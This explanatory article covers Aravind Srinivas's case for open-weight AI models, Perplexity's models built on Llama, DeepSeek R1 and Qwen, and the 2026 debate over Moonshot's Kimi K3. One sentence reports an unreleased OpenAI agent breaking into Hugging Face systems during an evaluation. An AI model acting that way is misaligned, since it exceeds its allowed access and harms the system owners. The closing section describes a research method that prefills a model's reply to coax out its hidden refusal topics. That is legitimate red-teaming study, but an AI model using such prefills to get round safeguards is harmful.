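# Aravind Srinivas on open-weight AI models

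## Who Srinivas is and what an open-weight model is

Aravind Srinivas is an Indian computer scientist and the chief executive of Perplexity, a San Francisco company he co-founded in 2022. Its AI search service answers questions in prose, with footnotes to the web pages it used. Since at least March 2024, he has publicly supported AI models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama family. He thinks they keep a handful of companies from controlling the technology, let smaller firms build on it, and make AI safer. He has made these arguments in interviews and short posts, often in answer to an interviewer's question, and his emphasis varies.

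### What a company gets when it downloads a model

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. To write text, the program splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and multiplies those by the weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights begin as random values. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After training on trillions of tokens, whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights, and a copy of them plus some standard software is enough to run it.

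Training has two phases. Pre-training is the first large run over text and accounts for most of the cost. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*, an interview from mid-2024, Srinivas said that poor post-training ruins the product, but that without good pre-training the model lacks the common sense that post-training builds on. Much of his case follows from this order, because a company that gets a pre-trained "base model" from someone else can skip the expensive phase and start with the cheaper one.

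Most of the leading American labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models closed. The developer of a closed model does not release the weights. Customers get access from the developer or its partners, usually through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Meta has done this with Llama, and France's Mistral with several of its models. China's DeepSeek and Alibaba have also released open-weight models.

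Anyone who has the file can run the model on hardware they choose, which affects price, speed and privacy. Srinivas said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Perplexity relied on OpenAI and Anthropic to build good infrastructure for their own models. For the Llama-based models it served itself, Perplexity's engineers could rewrite the low-level routines that run on the chips, and they worked with Nvidia to do it.

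Someone with the weights can also examine every intermediate calculation, whereas an API returns only text and whatever else the provider chooses to add. Researchers who study why a model refuses a request, or how a trick gets past its refusals, often need this access. Some closed providers sell a limited form of further training, but they set the terms and keep the resulting model on their servers. A company with the weights can post-train the model as heavily as it likes, which is how Perplexity made Sonar from Llama and R1 1776 from DeepSeek's R1.

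Finally, people who download a model can keep using it, whereas a closed provider can raise its price, retire a version or drop a customer. Critics of open weights point to the same permanence, because a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release cannot recall the copies.

Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of hardware. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, at the usual two bytes per weight, fills about 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two of them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest open-weight model as of July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many as that version of Llama 3. Srinivas conceded in an interview with the podcast host Wolfe (2024), *In conversation with Aravind Srinivas, CEO of Perplexity AI*, that most people just want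 an API and need somebody else to serve the model. Open weights still help them, because several hosting firms can offer the same model and compete on price.

### Why open weight is narrower than open source

With ordinary open-source software, a programmer can read the source code, change it and rebuild the program. Weights are more like the finished program than the source code. Further training can change them, but nobody can read from the weights what data the developer used or how the training went.

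The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the code for preparing the data, training the model and running it. They don't have to release the data itself, some of which they may have no right to share, but they must describe it in enough detail that others could build a substantially similar system. Hardly any well-known model meets this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Exceptions include Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025 with its data and training code.

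Without the training data and code, a company that builds on open weights cannot check whether the training text included copyrighted books or the answers to tests the model scores well on. It also cannot repeat the training with those faults corrected. Some critics call it "openwashing" to market such a model as open source. Srinivas, like most of the industry, uses "open source" loosely, and when he praises open-source models he nearly always means open-weight ones.

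### Two licences

A published file also comes with a licence, and licences differ a good deal. Meta's licence lets companies modify Llama and use it commercially without paying, under certain conditions. Users must follow a policy that rules out some purposes. Since Llama 3, products built on the model must also display "Built with Llama". The best-known condition is that a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a given version came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.

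Only a few companies are that big, and most of them compete with Meta. The count is fixed at the release date, so a start-up that later outgrows the limit keeps its rights to that version. Perplexity was far below the limit in March 2024, with just over a million daily users, according to The Verge's *Perplexity is ready to take on Google*.

DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence. This licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material for any purpose, provided that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. It has no size limit and no list of banned uses. Google could therefore build a product on R1 without asking permission, which it could not do with Llama. Despite this licence, R1 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, because DeepSeek did not release a full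 account of the training data.

### From Berkeley to Perplexity

Srinivas grew up in Chennai and studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. He told Wolfe that a professor there suggested he rebuild a DeepMind system that had learned to play Atari games, and that the resulting papers got him into the doctoral programme at the University of California, Berkeley. John Schulman, a researcher who later helped create ChatGPT, then invited him to intern at OpenAI. Srinivas found the experience humbling. He worked on generative models, the family that includes today's chatbots, and later interned at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The episode page of 20VC's *Perplexity's Aravind Srinivas on Will Foundation Models Commoditise* (2024) also lists a research internship at Google.

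According to Kahn (2025), in *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google killer*, his lodgings in London were so shabby that he often slept at the office. He found a history of Google in the library there, read it several times, and began to think he could start a company too. He finished his doctorate in 2021 and spent a year at OpenAI as a research scientist. So he learned firsthand what training a leading model involves, at companies that now keep their best models closed.

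Srinivas founded Perplexity in August 2022 with Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski. He first pitched investors glasses that would answer questions about whatever the wearer saw. The team then tried searching company databases, but no company would give them its data. A demonstration that searched public data, including Twitter posts, won over several early investors, among them Jeff Dean of Google and Yann LeCun.

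LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and is a leading advocate of open models. His stake in Perplexity fits Srinivas's views, but it is weak evidence that investors backed the company for those views, because Dean's employer sells closed models and the other backers include Jeff Bezos and Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models.

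### A customer of its competitors

Perplexity launched on 7 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT. Its first version combined OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with Microsoft's Bing search engine, and people in Silicon Valley called such products "wrappers" around someone else's model. The founders had decided not to build their own model. Srinivas told Kahn that they were broke and that a model could cost tens of millions of dollars. He also expected models to become commodities, with five or six companies already making them. In March 2024 he told The Verge that he would accept a billion dollars to train one but would not bet on succeeding, because OpenAI or Anthropic might have released the next generation by the time he finished. By then Perplexity was post-training open models for its own product while still paying for OpenAI's.

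Perplexity's suppliers also compete with it for users. ChatGPT searches the web. Google has added AI summaries to its search results, along with an "AI Mode" that works much like Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, competes with Google's Chrome. A supplier that wanted to hurt Perplexity could charge it more or hold back its newest model.

Srinivas plays down this danger. Goldman (2026) interviewed him in February 2026 for *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* about Computer, a Perplexity product that divides a long task among 19 models. Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated the work and wrote code, Gemini did deep research, Grok took quick, light jobs, and ChatGPT 5.2 handled long documents and wide searches. Each of these models comes from a company with its own assistant. Srinivas said that he was not worried about any of these companies limiting access, that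 Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations, and that Perplexity would adapt if access did change.

A buyer can be more relaxed about its suppliers when it has alternatives, and open models are one. In mid-2024 Srinivas said that growing usage meant choosing between spending perhaps $10 million to $20 million more on chips and paying a model provider $5 million to $10 million more for capacity. Buying chips is only an option if there is a good model to run on them. Closed models still matter a great deal to Perplexity's business. In January 2026 the company signed a three-year, $750 million cloud computing agreement with Microsoft, which also gave it access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

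Srinivas therefore has a commercial interest in good models that are free to download, and he is open about it. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was grateful to Meta "as a startup building in the space". This interest does not make his arguments wrong, but as a customer he also gains from cheap closed models. Perplexity has grown quickly using both kinds of model. It claimed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in March 2025, and in November 2026 its chief executive said that annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to a brief item on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026).

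### His main statements by date

- March 2024, to The Verge: pre-training its own model would be "a fool's errand" for Perplexity while others publish theirs.
- March 2024, to Wolfe: the future will mix open and closed models, and nobody should "overly depend on one provider".
- Mid-2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast: Meta's releases offer hope of more players than "two or three companies".
- Mid-2024, same interview: a dangerous technology needs "more eyeballs on it", and access to computing concentrates power more than access to weights does.
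- July 2025, to Kahn: companies will have to stand out by the products they build on top of models.
- January 2026, as LatestLY reported: multi-billion-dollar data centres will matter less as AI becomes more efficient.
- February 2026, to Goldman: "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool."
- July 2026, a company position: Perplexity and more than twenty other firms publish a letter against premature US restrictions on open-weight models.

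In March 2024, Srinivas expected open models to improve quickly but still trail the best closed one, and that forecast has held up well. Mozilla reported that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines many tests, and open models held the next four, with a lag of about four months. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, put the lag at two to five months in its autumn report, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Open source*.

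His larger claims are harder to settle. He believes that published weights keep a few labs from controlling AI, but he also says that power may end up with whoever can afford the computing, and people who download the weights still need chips. He also believes that wide access makes AI safer by helping people find a model's faults and guard against them. Fridman objected that some of those people will mean harm.

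## Whether open models limit the power of a few AI companies

Srinivas spoke most plainly about concentration of power in June 2024, when Fridman asked him about Mark Zuckerberg's support for open source. He said Meta's releases gave hope of more players "instead of two or three companies controlling the most capable models". He thought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was already close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, and did a bit worse mainly on unusual requests. He expected the 405-billion-parameter version, which Meta had not yet released, to roughly match or beat GPT-4.

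He had made a more modest case in March, when he told Wolfe that people should not depend too heavily on one provider and should be able to customise a model for whatever they are building. Open models don't have to be the best for that, and even a slightly weaker one gives a customer something to switch to. Srinivas didn't expect them to be the best, because by the time Llama caught up with GPT-4, OpenAI would have had more than a year to build a successor.

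The two remarks partly conflict. If open models always trail, the few companies he was worried about keep the most capable models. Open models can still make that control less valuable, because fewer customers need the best models. The size of this effect depends on how far open models trail and on whether someone keeps releasing them.

### Why he counted on Meta

Srinivas told Wolfe that Meta was probably the only company with both the money and the incentive to keep releasing strong models. Advertising paid for Meta's research, and by his count the company had bought 600,000 H100s. Meta also had no cloud business, so it had few products that a free model would compete with. Google sells computing power and access to its models, so a free copy of its best model would compete with its own products.

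Srinivas didn't attribute Zuckerberg's release of Llama to generosity. When outside engineers build on Llama instead of OpenAI's models, they work out how to make it faster, run it on phones and other small devices, and personalise it by training only a small share of its weights. Meta can then use what they publish in its own products, and it has the users and money to do so at scale.

Zuckerberg made his own case for open models in a July 2024 letter that accompanied the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and he compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that had overtaken commercial versions of Unix. Srinivas praised the letter and used a similar comparison two years later.

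Commercial motives can change, as Meta's did. In April 2025 the company published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but not those of Behemoth, a much larger model it previewed at the same time. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, and did not release the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta still supports open weights as a policy, and in July 2026 it signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Perplexity also signed.

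Srinivas was wrong to think that so much depended on Meta, because other companies kept releasing open-weight models when Meta pulled back from doing so. OpenAI and Google now offer open-weight models but reserve their most capable models for their own services (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026.

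Chinese labs have a motive for publishing their weights that Srinivas did not discuss with Wolfe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that US export controls leave these labs short of advanced chips. If a lab publishes its weights, hosting companies elsewhere can run the model on hardware they have already paid for and reach users the lab could not serve. Moonshot AI could not meet demand in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3. Judging by the headline of 20VC's *Aravind Srinivas* (2026), a June 2026 interview, Srinivas thinks export controls helped China more than they hurt it.

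### A model for India

The leading open models come from the United States and China, so a company in a third country still depends on what foreign labs decide to publish. Srinivas discussed India's position in January 2025, around the time DeepSeek released R1. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, had argued that Indians should build applications on existing models and leave the expensive training to others.

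Srinivas wrote on X that India had fallen into a trap he knew from running Perplexity by assuming that training a model had to cost a fortune. He thought the country should train models as well as use them. He offered $1 million of his own money and five hours a week of his time to an Indian team that would train its own models and release them openly.

A million dollars could have gotten a team started, but the team would soon have needed other backers. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model it used to make R1, cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments.

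When he made the offer, Srinivas also acknowledged a limit of open weights. Newer models soon surpass the ones people have downloaded, and a country whose engineers have never trained a large model has to wait for someone else to release the next one.

### Sun Microsystems and the price of hardware

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, Srinivas compared the companies that sell AI from the cloud to Sun Microsystems. Sun sold expensive servers with its own processors and version of Unix, and it prospered during the dot-com boom. Then its customers found they could run Linux, which was free, on cheap machines with Intel chips. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 for a small fraction of its peak value.

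Linux could not have done this to Sun without the cheap machines, so the comparison depends on what hardware an open model needs. The memory its weights take up gives a rough estimate. In bytes, that is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Engineers often compress weights from 16 bits to 4, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 35 gigabytes for its weights, which fits on a single H100 or in a laptop with plenty of memory.

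K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Part of the difference comes from Moonshot's MXFP4 format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 weights, raising the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot probably stores some layers at higher precision, which would account for the rest.

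Twenty H100s would have just enough memory to hold those weights. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, used 16 chips with more memory each to run one copy. Moonshot AI recommends systems of 64 or more chips in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026).

K3's design reduces the computation needed for each token but not the memory needed to run the model. The model has 896 groups of weights, or "experts", and a routing step picks 16 of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only 104 billion parameters, according to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*. The next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in memory.

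A 70-billion-parameter model is comparable to Linux on a cheap PC. K3 is more like free software for a mainframe, so its threat to the closed labs depends on hosting companies competing hard on price. At first they did not. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison counted seven providers offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That was not cheap for a Chinese model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) placed it closer to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models.

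The licence may also limit competition. A company must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it sells hosted access to models and its group earns more than $20 million over any twelve months. Perplexity earns far more than that, so it would need an agreement to sell access to K3. A host that needs Moonshot's consent still depends on one provider, whereas Linux has never come with such a condition.

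Srinivas told Fridman in 2024 that researchers might be able to train a small model to reason well without making it memorise so many facts. If they succeeded, he said, developers would no longer need giant clusters for training, and the leading labs would lose much of their advantage. He valued open models partly because they give outsiders a base for such experiments. Small models have improved since then, but the best open models have also grown larger. Meta's largest open model in mid-2024 had 405 billion parameters, and K3 has seven times as many.

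### Kimi K3 and the argument over a ban

K3 worried Washington because it came close to the best American models and anyone would soon be able to download it. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July and published them that day, along with tools for running the model efficiently.

In 2025 the US Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a government licence. By July 2026, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were weighing milder steps, such as procurement rules and security warnings, that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it.

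The White House official Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips it should not have had. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported a further charge that Moonshot had distilled American models, meaning it had trained K3 on their output. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account.

A ban would have had limited reach. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that US regulators cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing a file. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argued that developers elsewhere would keep using the model while American researchers fell behind. But a ban could have kept K3 off American hosting services, where most American customers would look for it. It could also have taken away a source of base models for companies such as Perplexity, which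 had already built on DeepSeek's R1.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, argued against open weights in a post on X, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. A lab spends heavily on a training run and expects to earn that back by charging for access. If someone else gives away a model that is nearly as good, hosting companies can sell it for little more than the cost of running it, and investors have less reason to fund the next training run. Ball expected the state to end up providing AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism".

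Srinivas's comparison with Sun describes much the same sequence of events, but it doesn't answer Ball's question of who will pay for the next frontier model if the closed labs lose their margins as Sun did. Companies that sold servers and support had good reason to pay engineers to improve Linux. A training run is harder to fund that way, because someone has to provide a very large sum before there is anything to share. Srinivas came close to making this point in 2024, when he told Wolfe that only a company with Meta's advertising profits could afford to give its models away.

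Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejected Ball's argument, saying that he misunderstood how markets create value. Chan gave Krywko a more concrete answer, that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access after other companies begin to host K3. Prices in K3's first days support him, since most hosts matched Moonshot's price instead of undercutting it. The licence also lets Moonshot charge the large hosts. A few days of prices are not enough to show whether this income will pay for K3's successors.

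Much of the public quarrel concerned Ball's separate prediction that the Trump administration would settle on creating legal risk for companies that used Chinese models, and that this would be its best strategy. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture to benefit his new employer. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called him a village idiot. Axios reported in *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) that Ball then wrote that he had not meant to recommend poorly justified pressure against Chinese AI. This clarified his view on policy but did not change his argument about investment.

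The industry letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity. OpenAI and Google joined the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August.

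The signatories' argument about concentration is similar to the one Srinivas made in 2024. They argue that open weights increase competition among developers, cloud companies, chip makers and application builders, and prevent customers from being locked into one supplier. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter does not mention China, and companies signed it, not their executives. Perplexity is therefore on record against premature restrictions on open models in general, but Srinivas himself does not appear to have taken a public position on a ban.

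*US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was still considering one in late August. By 15 October, it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou described a narrower response that included support for American open models and limits on government purchases, while Anthropic added technical defences against distillation.

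### How far open models trail

Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones in September 2026. Analysts usually measure this gap by taking the best open model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model first reached it. The estimate depends on which tests are used, and K3's results varied a good deal from test to test.

In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for hard-to-find facts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4, Fable 5 scored 28.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3. On these figures, Perplexity would lose little by using an open model for web search, which is its business, while a physics laboratory would have more reason to pay for a closed model.

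In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. His estimate was informal, but he gave reasons to distrust the model's benchmark scores. Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens than rival models need, and he thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work. Moonshot itself acknowledged a noticeable gap in user experience.

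Zvi also thought K3 was partly distilled from other models. Distillation helps a lab keep up with the models it copies but is a poor way to overtake them. If open developers rely on it heavily, they depend on the closed labs for their progress, and a lag of a few months could become permanent. Open models would still suit a customer who wants a second supplier, but they would do much less to reduce the closed labs' control over the most capable models.

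Comparisons of public models also leave out models that the labs have not released. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face during an evaluation. Open models trail unreleased models like that one by longer than the published estimates.

### Who can afford to run them

Srinivas himself raised the most awkward objection later in the 2024 interview, when he asked Fridman to imagine AI systems that work on one problem for a week or a month. Someone in 2016 might have asked such a system how to make a model a hundred times better with the same computing power, and received the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He valued that answer at about a trillion dollars, so it would be well worth paying $100 million for it. But only a few rich people and well-funded companies could pay that much, and Fridman added nations to the list.

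Srinivas said that in that world, access to computing concentrates power more than access to weights does. He was more concerned about who can afford to start the job than about who owns the chips, since the owner might be an ordinary cloud provider. He concluded that the debate about dangerous weights was "really flawed" and that what mattered was how people applied AI and who had access to it.

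Open weights can remove only the developer's profit from the price of using a model. K3 costs $15 per million tokens of output, so $100 million buys about 6.7 trillion tokens. If competition among hosts halved the price, the same job would still cost $50 million, far more than a university department or a small company could afford.

Open models give customers more choice about whose chips to rent. Alibaba said that K3 could run on a system built with Alibaba's processors, and engineers had adapted the model to a platform that uses Huawei's, as Feng reported. This makes it harder for any one cloud company or chip maker to shut a customer out. But a wider choice of chips does not increase the supply of electricity, which Srinivas was describing as AI's bottleneck by June 2026, according to 20VC's headline.

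But in January of that year, he had expected efficient AI to make giant data centres less important. Both views could be right if cheap hardware comes to handle everyday requests while the hardest problems still need a data centre. Open weights would then weaken the large companies' control over ordinary uses of AI, but not do much to weaken their control over the answers he valued at a trillion dollars. The July letter includes a request to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing, but does not specify an amount or who should pay.

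## What Perplexity has built on open-weight models

Srinivas's most practical argument for open weights is that they help companies that cannot afford a full training run. He told Fridman in June 2024 that open source gives such companies "a good base model to start with". They can then experiment with post-training, for instance to find out whether a small model can learn to reason well.

Srinivas described one such experiment, a method called STaR, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. An engineer starts with questions and their correct answers, and the model writes out its reasoning before answering each one. When it gets an answer wrong, the engineer shows it the right one and asks for reasoning that would have led there. The engineer then trains the model on all of these explanations and repeats the process with harder questions. Srinivas imagined a score on a maths test rising from 30% to 75%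 or 80% this way. He added that nobody had yet shown that such gains carry over to other kinds of work.

In a post on 27 June 2026, Srinivas predicted more broadly that every enterprise will tune models around its own knowledge. He did not mention open weights, and a company could do some of this tuning through a closed provider, so the post supports his case for customising models more than his case for publishing them.

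Perplexity's product suits this approach. Its search system finds relevant pages and passes extracts to a language model, which writes the answer from them. Srinivas compared this to an exam where students can bring their notes. A model that can look things up needs to memorise less, but it has to pick out the right passages and cite them correctly. A company can teach those skills in post-training.

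| Model | Open-weight base | Did Perplexity publish its version? |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-7b-online and pplx-70b-online (2023) | Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B | No |
| Sonar (2024–25) | Llama 3, then 3.1, then 3.3 70B | No |
| R1 1776 (February 2025) | DeepSeek R1 | Yes, under the MIT licence |
| Search model (April 2026) | Alibaba's Qwen | Not announced |

### The online models of 2023

In November 2023 Perplexity released two models that could draw on current web pages. The company intended them to fix two common faults of language models, outdated information and invented facts, according to *Perplexity Debuts 2 Online LLMs with With Real-Time Knowledge* (2023). The smaller model was based on Mistral 7B and the larger on Llama 2 70B. Perplexity fine-tuned both and connected them to its own search index, which supplied short extracts from web pages, as Maginative reported in *Perplexity Unveils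 Two New Online LLMs for Up-To-Date, Accurate Answers*.

Perplexity then asked human testers to compare the answers with those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. The testers saw the answers in random order, chose a favourite on each of three criteria and gave an overall rating. The Decoder reported that they preferred both Perplexity models on every measure. The smaller Perplexity model had only a tenth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, so its win suggests that search and a little extra training can make up for a large difference in size when a model answers questions from the web. But Perplexity ran the test itself and didn't include GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

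Perplexity sold access to the two models through its API and did not release the weights. LLM Reference's *PPLX Models by Perplexity Labs* lists their licence as proprietary. The API had also offered other companies' open models, including Mistral 7B and three versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama, according to Geeky Gadgets. Hosting these models made their open weights useful to customers who only wanted an API.

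### Sonar

By mid-2024 Perplexity had post-trained Llama 3 to summarise, cite its sources and keep track of long conversations. It named the result Sonar and let paying users choose it instead of GPT-4o or Claude 3. Srinivas told Fridman that Sonar was faster than those models but still behind GPT-4o on questions that needed more reasoning. Fridman asked whether he hoped Sonar would become the dominant model in the product. "We don't care," he answered, because users want a good answer and don't mind whose model produced it.

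Perplexity moved Sonar to Llama 3.1 and then, in February 2025, to Llama 3.3 70B. It trained this last version further to make answers more accurate and easier to read, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches new ultra-fast AI search model Sonar*. Perplexity ran the model on chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras (2025) gave the speed as 1,200 tokens per second, enough to write a 300-token answer in a quarter of a second.

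Ordinary chips can't easily reach that speed because they read memory too slowly. Producing one token with Llama 3.3 70B requires reading all 140 gigabytes of its weights. At 1,200 tokens per second, that comes to 168 terabytes a second for a single answer, unless engineers find a shortcut. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so even eight working together would fall far short. Cerebras keeps the weights in memory on the wafer itself, where the processor can read them much faster. Because Perplexity had Llama's weights, it could move the model to Cerebras without asking Meta.

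Perplexity's claims about quality are harder to assess. It reported that Sonar beat GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on user satisfaction by a wide margin, did better than the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and came close to GPT-4o. Hi-Network noted that the company gave no details of its testing. Perplexity had also trained Sonar to be readable, and people can be satisfied with a clear answer that is wrong. The results are decent evidence that users liked Sonar but weak evidence that it was more accurate.

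### The move to Qwen

In April 2026 Srinivas wrote on X that Perplexity had post-trained a model on top of Alibaba's Qwen. The new model was already serving "a significant chunk" of daily traffic, and he intended it to serve all default traffic "pretty soon". He did not call it Sonar, so it is unclear whether Sonar now runs on Qwen.

Earlier Perplexity systems used one model to decide which tools to call and another to write the summary, while the new model does both. Srinivas described it as Pareto optimal on accuracy and cost, meaning no rival in the comparison was more accurate without also costing more.

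PulseAugur's *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers* describes how Perplexity trained the model in two stages. In the first, the model learned from examples to follow instructions and answer safely. The second used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores depended on both correctness and user preference. Rewarding preference alone could teach a model to write answers that merely sound right.

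Perplexity claimed, based on its own comparison, that its Qwen models matched or beat GPT models on factuality at a lower cost. If that is true, it is the best support yet for Srinivas's practical argument, because Perplexity was ready to rely on an adapted open model for most of its ordinary questions.

Perplexity has also built a product that needs an open model. Portable Computer, launched in August 2026, is an agent that runs on the user's own hardware. Most software of this kind sends its requests to a leading model through an API, but Portable Computer uses Qwen3.8-27B, according to 机器之心's *端侧模型专用Harness，用Qwen3.8-27B实现「零成本推理」* (2026). The headline describes this as "zero-cost inference". There is no fee per token, but the user still pays for the machine and the electricity. According to 财闻's *硅谷AI独角兽转投阿里千问* (2026), Perplexity has run it on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with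 128 gigabytes of memory. That is more than enough for the model's weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Perplexity's contribution is the software that gives the model tasks and tools.

### DeepSeek R1 and R1 1776

Soon after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Perplexity began hosting it for its users. Srinivas praised R1 but warned about censorship and propaganda. Hosting the model kept users' questions off DeepSeek's servers but did not remove the censorship. DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid or deflect certain topics, and the weights Perplexity downloaded reflected that training.

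In a blog post quoted by eWeek, Perplexity later wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". The wording was odd because Perplexity had already been offering R1, but the problem was real. Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. TBPN Digest's *Perplexity open-sources r1-1776, a uncensored DeepSeek r1 variant* (2025) dates the release to 18 February 2025.

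The article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity made the training data. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise questions about them in several languages. The classifier picked out 40,000 user prompts, and the team discarded any that contained personal information. Perplexity then produced factual answers to the remaining prompts, with step-by-step reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on these prompts and answers.

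Writing the training answers was one of the hardest parts of making R1 1776. Perplexity has not disclosed where it got those answers or the reasoning that accompanied them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. People who download the model can run and change it, but they can't check the answers about Taiwan or Tibet that Perplexity trained it on.

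To test for censorship, Perplexity gave several models 1,000 prompts on commonly censored topics. Human and AI judges rated whether each answer was evasive or censored outright. They found no censorship in R1 1776's answers, but found it in the original R1's answers to about 85% of the sensitive questions. The rate was about 73% for DeepSeek-V3, 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini and zero for GPT-4o.

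Perplexity also checked whether the new training had damaged R1's reasoning. Scores on three tests of language and maths changed by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. The largest drop was on another test, AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, where the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. AIME has 30 problems, so the drop is about a third of one problem, too little to show the model got worse.

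### What an independent test found

A model that fails none of 1,000 prompts probably fails fewer than 0.3% of similar ones. But that estimate applies only to the version tested and the kinds of questions Perplexity asked. Outside researchers found a problem with a different version, a smaller R1 1776 model.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds topics a model refuses, without anyone having to guess them in advance. The program writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. The model often then lists topics it would normally avoid. The program uses each new topic to prompt for more, much as a web crawler follows links. To check each topic, it has the model write six requests about it and try to answer them. If the model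 fails to answer at least half, the program counts the topic as refused.

The researchers first tried the method on Tulu 3, whose developers had published its safety training data, and found 31 of the 36 topics in that data. They then tried it on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Perplexity had made this version from a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1.

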